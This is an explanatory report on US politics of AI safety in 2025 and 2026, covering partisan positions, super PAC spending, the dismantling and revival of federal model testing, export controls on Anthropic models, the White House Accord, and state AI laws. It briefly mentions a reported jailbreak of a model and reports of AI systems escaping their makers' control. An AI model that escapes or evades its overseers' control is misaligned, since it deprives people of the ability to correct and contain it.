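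Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not say which kind of safety he meant. That July, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. His administration's AI plan, published the same day, called for testing the most advanced models for national security risks, such as whether they could help someone build a weapon. His officials had turned against the word "safety" and guardrails on speech, but they still supported this kind of testing.

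### The argument over catastrophe in 2026

That distinction became harder to see in 2026. In June the administration intervened over the release of Fable, an advanced Anthropic model, which suggested that it saw some danger. In September, AI company insiders warned publicly of catastrophe, and several of the industry's leaders called for a slowdown. Trump attacked the "doomers" online. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. At his summit later that month, Trump argued that AI companies should "self-regulate".

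For the first time, the president was giving his voters a clear cue about catastrophic risk itself. He objected that slowing down would help China, an argument that had little to do with wokeness. Other Republicans were more cautious. Rothschild called their views "more nuanced", and Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed federal safety rules with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

Democrats were slow to adopt the opposite position. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI, even after Trump had ordered his administration to sue states that regulated it. According to a Financial Times report described by Futurism, party strategists advised Democratic candidates not to antagonise the industry. Some campaigned for stricter rules anyway, including James Talarico in Texas, according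 to Bove (2026) in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*.

By mid-September, Democrats in Congress were alarmed enough about AI that a left-wing magazine made fun of them. In that article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were quickly spending their investors' money, and recommended using existing laws instead of panicking. On November 25, three weeks after their party won Congress, top Democrats demanded new restrictions following an Axios report on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies, according to Mills (2026) in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.

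### Rival donors in both parties

The donors have not divided by party. Most of them work through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
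| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Structure | One arm for Democrats, one for Republicans | One arm for Democrats, one for Republicans |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave its millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million.

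Their biggest fight was in a Democratic primary. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* had reported in November 2025 that the industry's early attacks helped his campaign. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have defeated Bores without changing how the district's representative will vote on the issue.

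The industry's supporters did badly in November too. Their largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million spent by groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry more broadly. Leading the Future launched with around $100 million and ended the cycle with just over $20 million, but according to Stan it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

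These results are weak evidence of which party voters associate with safety. Republicans lost many seats in 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI, and win rates depend on which races a group enters. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main network backed winners in 86 of 93 races mostly by choosing candidates who were certain to win anyway.

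Many voters who were angry about AI also had data centres in mind. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats. But *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in September, found that Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their own community, by 52% to 18%. People who opposed local data centres mentioned land, natural resources and electricity bills as well as distrust of AI. A politician can therefore win their votes by blocking data centres without supporting tests for dangerous models.

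### Punished but not championed

Leicht argued in 2025 that AI safety was in "the worst of both worlds". Republicans saw it as Biden-era regulation and retaliated against it, but Democrats did not care enough to defend it. Hardly any of them had campaigned on AI rules or protested at Vance's speech. A cause tied to one party can at least advance when that party wins power, he wrote, and the next majority rarely manages to undo everything the last one passed. But AI safety was not tied closely enough to the Democrats to benefit from their victories.

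He also thought that safety advocates lacked the other usual sources of influence. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Quiet deals between the parties were difficult, in his view, because they work best for measures that carry little political risk, and supporting AI safety was politically risky.

Leicht's description of the Democrats is now out of date in important respects. Their leaders are demanding restrictions, both leading candidates in a prominent primary campaigned on safety, and the number of Americans who treat AI as a priority has tripled since December 2025. Leicht himself expected in a later essay, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, that growing public interest and money from pro-regulation groups would make Democrats less afraid of Leading the Future. Still, the party has not agreed on a plan, and demanding a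 law in November 2026 was much easier than giving up other priorities to pass one.

The Republican half of his claim was right about 2025. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht suggested that the technology investors around Trump attacked safety advocates partly because it was politically safe. No Republican senator belonged to the safety movement, whereas attacking people worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party. The political risk has grown as Republican voters have become more interested in AI. Because 73% of them put safety ahead of innovation, a Republican who mocks safety could now offend his own side, though Trump still did so in September.

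From January 2027 Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote, but Trump can still veto them. By the end of his term, Democrats could be fully identified as the party of AI safety without having passed a law that would be hard for a later Republican majority to repeal.

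## What happened to federal AI safeguards after the change of president in 2025?

Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI models when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The federal safeguards were an executive order, some agency memos, a small testing centre and a few agreements with companies, and a president could undo nearly all of them quickly. Trump revoked the order on his first day. But by the summer of 2026, his administration was asking to see new models before their release and had made one company withdraw two models.

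### The parts of Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden's 36-page order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), assigned tasks to much of the federal government. On January 20, 2025, Trump cancelled it together with 77 other Biden actions. It was item (ggg), the 59th of the 78 on the list, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it. Three days later, Trump signed another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), in which he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that had resulted from Biden's order. The parts of Biden's order then had different outcomes. The last two rows of the table show separate orders that Biden signed in his final week, included for comparison.

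| Safeguard | Under Biden | By December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Developers had to report them, along with safety test results | The duty ended with the order; a voluntary offer of early access replaced part of it in June 2026 | Revoked, partly revived |
| AI Safety Institute | Tested models and wrote guidance | Still tests models, as CAISSI | Renamed twice |
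| Testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 | Kept and extended |
| Risk framework for companies | A voluntary guide from 2023, with a 2024 supplement on generative AI | Still voluntary; Trump's 2025 AI plan called for cuts to the text | Kept, with a rewrite ordered |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Minimum precautions for AI that affects safety or rights | Minimum precautions for "high-impact" AI | Rewritten |
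| Provisions on bias | Agencies had to guard against discrimination by algorithms | Trump ended them and ordered agencies to avoid "woke AI" | Revoked |
| AI infrastructure (separate order) | Opened federal land to data centres, with clean-energy conditions | Trump replaced it in July 2025 and dropped those conditions | Revoked and rewritten |
| Cybersecurity (separate order) | Set security duties for agencies and their software suppliers | Trump amended it in June 2025 and kept much of it | Rewritten |

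The reporting duty was the order's strongest part because it was mandatory. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making it a permanent regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Developers would have had to report every quarter on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including their plans for the next six months (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024). Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second would also have had to report. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to train a model that exceeded the limit.

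The department had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, and an agency can simply stop work on a proposal. Finishing it in the last months of 2024 would not have helped much, because the department had taken more than ten months to publish its proposal, and by then the August cut-off for protection from the Congressional Review Act had passed. The duty's party label gave Trump a reason to end it, but the slow start made it easy to end.

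The risk framework was better protected because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, wrote it under a statute that Congress passed before Biden took office. Revoking Biden's order therefore left it in place. In his July 2025 AI plan, Trump told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies can keep using the older text because both versions are voluntary.

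Parts of Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI also survived. His Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had set minimum precautions for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" systems in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's OMB replaced that memo in April 2025 and merged the two categories into one, called "high-impact". According to Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*, the new memo still requires extra precautions for such systems, along with a chief AI officer and a governance board at each agency. One expert quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* found "more overlap than I expected". A 2020 statute requires OMB to issue guidance of this kind, so withdrawing Biden's memo without replacing it was not really an option.

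Some changes are harder to see in the text. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes chief AI officers in their new role as "change agents and AI advocates". The Federation of American Scientists points out that agencies now have to build more of their own compliance systems, which small agencies may be unable to do.

The provisions on bias fared worst. Besides revoking them, Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give less priority to "disparate impact", the legal doctrine under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because its results are unequal. Challenges to biased algorithms usually rely on this doctrine because intent is seldom provable when software makes the decision.

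Biden's three orders allow a rough comparison because they had the same author and legal form. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Executive Order 14110, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. Few voters had heard of the other two. Trump replaced the infrastructure order after six months with one that had much the same purpose, and he edited the cybersecurity order. This pattern fits the idea that a party label hastens revocation. But Trump also wanted data centres and secure networks, and three orders are too few to separate the effect of the label from that of the content.

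### From AISI to CAISSI

Biden's Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the results and left out the other leading developers. The institute did publish some results, including joint tests with its British counterpart in late 2024.

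The US AI Safety Institute lost its director in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and its staff did not join the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris. News outlets then reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, might dismiss about 500 recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old and consisted largely of recent hires, so the dismissals could have closed it without an announcement. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer people.

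In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its main tasks stayed much the same. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also asked it to evaluate foreign rivals' models, and that autumn CAISI published a critical report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic", and the centre's emphasis did change. But at the end of 2025 it was still testing models and publishing its findings.

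Most of the damage came in 2026, when the administration had become more interested in the centre's work. A director hired in April lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May NIST changed the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 200 outside organisations at its launch in 2024, to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National reported that the consortium would concentrate on "innovation and adoption" but continue some of its earlier work.

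In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company that the centre inspects.

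The centre then became less independent of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that three senior officials from the centre would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

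Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics worry the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money, which it needs with a budget of $10 million a year. The critics have the stronger argument as long as the reports stay secret, because outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened them. The same article compares the centre with the federal car-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

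A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour also dropped the word "safety", renaming it the AI Security Institute, and said that it would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute still publishes its findings and has about eight times CAISI's budget, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller than America's. Neither the change of governing party nor the change of name has seriously weakened it. One likely reason is that neither party had campaigned against it.

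### The June 2026 order

The change in Washington began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described panic over Mythos, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match it. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

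An executive order took longer. Trump called one off in late May, worried that it would hold back growth, according to a DIGITIMES headline. An earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out is longer than a whole product cycle. The version that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows up to 30. It takes up three pages and sets out a voluntary process:

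1. A developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that banks, hospitals and utilities, for example, can fix their systems before attackers get similar tools.

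The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found software flaws. It explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service found some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked, but saw a shift from safety to security. It also saw gaps, since developers can decline to take part and the order provides no new money.

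Because the tests concern hacking, they could miss other dangers. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon might never count as "covered". Biden's reporting duty depended mainly on how much computing a developer used, which is a crude measure but doesn't require guessing the danger in advance.

### Export controls and the unpublished framework

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The company presumably did so because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. Both models were available again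 on July 1.

The government had not first tested the models against any agreed standard. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety limits. The article also raised the possibility that the administration was punishing Anthropic out of dislike, since the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss without a published standard.

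On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and that the company objected to the arrangement becoming permanent. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on July 8. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

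Think tanks on the right and left called this de facto licensing. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary programme had been compulsory in practice from the start. On the left, the Center for American Progress said in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the Anthropic case was an implicit threat to every other developer. RANE, a risk consultancy, worried instead that the restrictions would help Chinese competitors.

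Just Security argued that the June order invokes no statute that could support compulsory licensing, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to require licenses without one. Export controls do rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and it does not cover when an American company may release a model to Americans.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary framework in August but did not publish them. CBS News (2026) found them still secret in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may also share a model with other governments. After a non-profit sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration agreed in September to produce documents. In November it declined to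 produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, imagines a president giving an advanced model to his own party's national committee before an election and keeping it from the other party. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but if the rules are secret, the other party would have trouble finding out.

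### The White House Accord

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". They signed the White House Accord with him on September 29. The accord is voluntary, like the promises Biden obtained from AI developers in July 2023. The administration did not at first say how it would monitor the companies.

Deadlines came later. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired the auditors. Even so, specific deadlines make failures easier to notice than a general promise to be careful would.

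On the four measures of survival, the federal safeguards stood like this in early December 2026:

| Safeguard | Legal force | Operation | Openness and independence | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and its agreements | None; companies take part by choice | Continues, on $10 million a year and without a permanent head | No public reports; staff answer informally to the White House | Five leading developers have signed |
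| June order and framework | Binds agencies only; the next president can revoke it | Framework finished; clearinghouse launched in July | Order public, framework secret | OpenAI delayed a release when asked |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Binding | Used once, for about three weeks | No published test or threshold | Complete; Anthropic went further than the controls required |
| White House Accord | None | Teams and auditors not due until the end of December | Outside auditors, but each company hires its own | Too early to judge |

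Only the export controls could compel a company to do anything, and they were the least explained. They probably also account for some of the compliance in the row above. OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" delay two weeks after the government took a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the best way to get the model to everyone, and both explanations could be true.

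### What brought testing back

New capabilities best explain the timing. The administration had described AI testing as a matter of national security since the summer of 2025, but for most of a year this produced little beyond CAISI's existing work. Within a month of Mythos's arrival, the Commerce Department had signed three more developers. GPT-5.5 soon had similar abilities, so the administration could no longer treat the problem as one company's publicity. The Accord also followed new evidence about capabilities, in this case reports of uncontrolled AI systems.

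Because of the talk of security, when testing returned, the NSA was put in charge of deciding which models it covered, and the tests were classified and limited to hacking. The talk of security also made secrecy easier to defend. Secrecy is reasonable for some of the material, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, but the case for keeping the rules on early access secret is much weaker.

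Trump could also bring testing back without admitting that Biden had been right about anything. In the first lines of the June order, he boasts of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, and on the next page he invites those developers to show the government their models before release. Later that month, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, the White House was still saying that AI shouldn't be regulated, even as it intervened case by case without clear rules.

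It is hard to say how much this mattered, because nobody knows what Trump would have done in 2026 if Biden's order had still been in force. His treatment of the cybersecurity order suggests that he can accept a Democrat's policy if it deals with security and his supporters don't know about it. Most likely a president of either party would have wanted to test a model like Mythos, but it was politically easier for Trump to say so once testing had a new name and was associated with his own administration.

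The interruption still did harm. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the improvised decisions of June on the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks. He said it had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the necessary experts. He exaggerates a little, because CAISI's staff had kept testing models throughout. But they were few and had just lost a director, and the officials who decided to pull Fable 5 apparently acted without any formal test from them.

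## Can states keep a safeguard that Washington drops?

A party that loses power in Washington still governs many states, and it can maintain a safeguard there until it regains power nationally. While the Trump administration was replacing Joe Biden's AI rules with voluntary and partly secret arrangements, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require AI companies to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes.

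A state's rule can also protect people who live elsewhere. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state whose car standards others copied. A company will follow the strictest state's rule everywhere if it needs that state's customers and if making two versions of its product costs more than making one. AI models fit both conditions well. A lab trains one model and sells it across the country, so a test it runs to satisfy California also protects people in Texas. Vaccine advice has no such effect, since a recommendation in Oregon doesn't protect a child in Florida.

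Pre-emption is the main threat to a state safeguard. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which prevents them from being stricter. Companies can also sue, for instance by arguing that a state is interfering with trade between states. If the state's rule survives, the country may end up with two sets of rules, divided by party. Jessica Bulman-Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Partisan Federalism* (2014) that states often resist Washington on behalf of whichever party is out of power there, and that people can identify with a state their party governs even if they live somewhere else. A state that keeps a safeguard after Washington drops it may therefore also tie that safeguard more closely to one party.

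### California's car standards

In 1967 Congress stopped states from setting their own vehicle emission standards but made an exception for California, which had been fighting smog for a decade. The state would need a federal waiver for each set of standards. George Murphy, a Republican senator from California, told Congress that his state would act as "a testing agent" for the country. It largely did, according to the history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. California required diagnostic equipment in new cars in 1988, two years before Congress did. The EPA has granted the state more than 100 waivers and has refused one outright only once.

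Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of them, and the states following California account for 39.7% of new cars and light trucks registered in the country. This gave California some protection during Donald Trump's first term. When his administration weakened the national standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California in 2019 to keep cutting emissions nationwide. General Motors and Toyota took Trump's side against the state, though General Motors switched within weeks of Biden's election.

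Carmakers were much less willing to follow California when its standards became harder to meet. A 2022 rule required 35% of new cars to be electric or plug-in hybrid in the 2026 model year, rising to 100% in 2035. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief. Their trade alliance urged members of Congress to overturn the rule's EPA waiver, according to Roll Call's *In CRA first, Senate blocks an EPA waiver after procedural change* (2025).

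The Senate voted 51 to 44 in May 2025 to revoke the waiver for California's car rule, using the Congressional Review Act against the parliamentarian's advice. Michigan Public noted that senators had overruled a parliamentarian only a handful of times in 90 years. They also revoked two waivers for trucks, one of them by 49 to 46, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate votes to undo California plan to ban gas cars, sidestepping parliamentarian*. Some Democrats opposed the car rule too, including 35 who voted against it in the House. Trump signed all three resolutions in June. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections in Vote on California Clean Cars* explains that losing a waiver also stops the states that copied the rule from enforcing it. California and those states together made up a third of the national car market.

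California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. In their complaint, summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's application, and that Congress meant the act only for general rules. They may lose, as the judge at a February 2026 hearing thought that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July the appeals court let groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case.

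The EPA then turned to older waivers, sending Congress six more in June and July 2026, including one from 2009. On September 2 federal judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to undo the submissions. She accused it of "Orwellian doublethink" for telling Congress that the waivers were rules when the waivers themselves stated that they were not. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026) called the ruling a key victory. But the order binds only the EPA, not Congress, and in December the Senate voted against one of the six, the waiver for ships in port. Shepardson points out that a future Democratic president could not easily reverse such a repeal.

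A private agreement did not hold companies to the standards either. In 2023 truck makers promised to meet California's standards even if a challenge to the state's authority succeeded. After Congress overturned the waivers, four of the truck makers sued California, arguing that federal law now pre-empted its programmes, according to *Daimler Truck North America LLC*, a court document in the case.

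### Vaccine advice by governor

Congress has not tried to stop states from giving their own vaccine advice, so vaccines show what states do when they are free to diverge from federal advice. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the federal vaccine committee in 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance. New York, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and several of their neighbours formed a similar group in the north-east. 80million notes in *States Take Action to 'Immunize' Vaccine Access* that some states were following the example of medical associations, which had begun to publish their own advice.

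The western states are still recommending vaccines. In September 2026 they issued joint guidance, which the Washington State Department of Health published as *West Coast Health Alliance 2026-2027 respiratory virus season immunization recommendations* (2026). In October their health officials urged people to get vaccinated, according to OPB's *Public health leaders say now is the time for vaccinations* (2026).

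Other states soon did the same. In an earlier count, KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* found 22 states that named a source other than the federal government for their recommendations, but only nine did so for every vaccine. By May 2026 the total was 30, including the District of Columbia, and 27 of them had stopped relying on federal advice for all childhood vaccines. The figures in KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) divide by party like this:

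| Governor's party | Departs from federal advice on all childhood vaccines | Departs on some | Follows federal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic (24 states and the District of Columbia) | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Republican (26 states) | 3 | 2 | 21 |

The governor's party matters more than how the state votes. Kansas and Kentucky usually vote Republican for president but have Democratic governors, and both departed from the federal advice. Virginia switched from the federal advice to that of paediatricians in February 2026, weeks after a Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, succeeded a Republican governor, News From The States reported. Nevada, New Hampshire and Vermont were the only states with Republican governors to depart completely from the federal advice.

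These states kept a source of vaccine advice available, which mattered most between January and March 2026, before a court restored most of the old federal schedule. But they could not maintain the whole system, because state coverage laws do not apply to employers that pay workers' medical bills themselves, and the federal government decides which vaccines are on the Vaccines for Children list.

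Some Republican-led states have used the same freedom to weaken safeguards. Florida announced in September 2025 that it would end all its vaccine mandates. Its health department can drop only mandates it created itself, and in August 2026 it proposed removing four vaccines from the school requirements: hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (a cause of meningitis) and pneumococcal disease (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The proposal would also let parents opt out on moral or ethical grounds, not just religious ones, according to CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*. The measles and polio requirements are in a state statute, so removing them would require a vote of the legislature.

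In October, Florida paused its plan to remove school vaccine mandates after opponents filed a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*). Even where one party controls a state, a written rule is slower to remove than a recommendation. CIDRAP's *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance* describes a study that found three states had limited what their own health departments could do or say about COVID-19.

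### The state AI laws

California's legislature returned to AI safety a few months after its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The new bill, SB 53, dropped the requirement that companies be able to shut a model down and focused on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
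| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, with changes agreed for 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Safety framework | Developers must publish one and follow it | Same | Similar |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Similar duty to report |
| Main difference | Protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous channel for them | Developers must register with the state | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

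The first two laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* calls them almost identical, and California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same maximum for a first violation in New York. The Illinois audits, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), are the first any state has required of these companies. They are the strictest part of the three laws because a company cannot comply just by describing its own precautions.

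Democrats control the government of all three states, but the votes did not always follow party lines. The California Senate, with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, so support came almost entirely from Democrats. In New York, the RAISE Act passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, later had the bill rewritten to resemble California's, which made it less strict than the version they had voted for.

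Republican-led states have also regulated AI, though usually for other harms. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bans AI systems built to encourage suicide, produce child abuse images or discriminate unlawfully. Utah regulates AI therapists, and North Dakota extended its harassment laws to cover robots used for stalking. Some Republicans have proposed laws closer to SB 53. The German Marshall Fund counted nine such state bills, four sponsored by Democrats, four by Republicans and one by members of both parties. The Republican bill in Utah would have gone further than California's law by requiring developers to publish plans for protecting children.

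These laws keep information public, which the federal government has mostly stopped doing. Anyone can read a framework published under SB 53, while the rules of the federal testing programme are still secret. But California has little record of enforcement so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the precautions that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. Most large labs published frameworks before any state required them, so it is hard to tell how much of their compliance comes from the law.

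### The fight over pre-emption

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, tried to keep a version of this ban in the Senate's bill by tying it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

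Senators were less united than that vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the Republican majority in the Senate could not agree among themselves. Some, like Cruz, thought state rules would slow the industry and help China. Others, like Blackburn, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices, or disliked the technology companies more than regulation.

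Trump sided with Cruz. In December 2025, after Republican leaders failed to add pre-emption to a defence bill, he ordered his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier thought this clashed with his supporters' populism. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected that an executive order cannot override state law. DeSantis has the better legal argument, since only Congress can pre-empt a state, but the threat of a lawsuit may still deter legislators from passing AI laws. The order exempted child-safety laws, which many Republicans wanted to keep.

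Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The main proposals for overriding state laws have changed since the Senate vote:

| Proposal | What it offers in place of state laws | What it does to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Republican budget bill, 2025 | Nothing | Blocks most AI laws for ten years |
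| Trump's order, December 2025 | A promised national framework | Threatens lawsuits and loss of funds |
| House draft, June 2026 | Audits of four leading labs, twice a year | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
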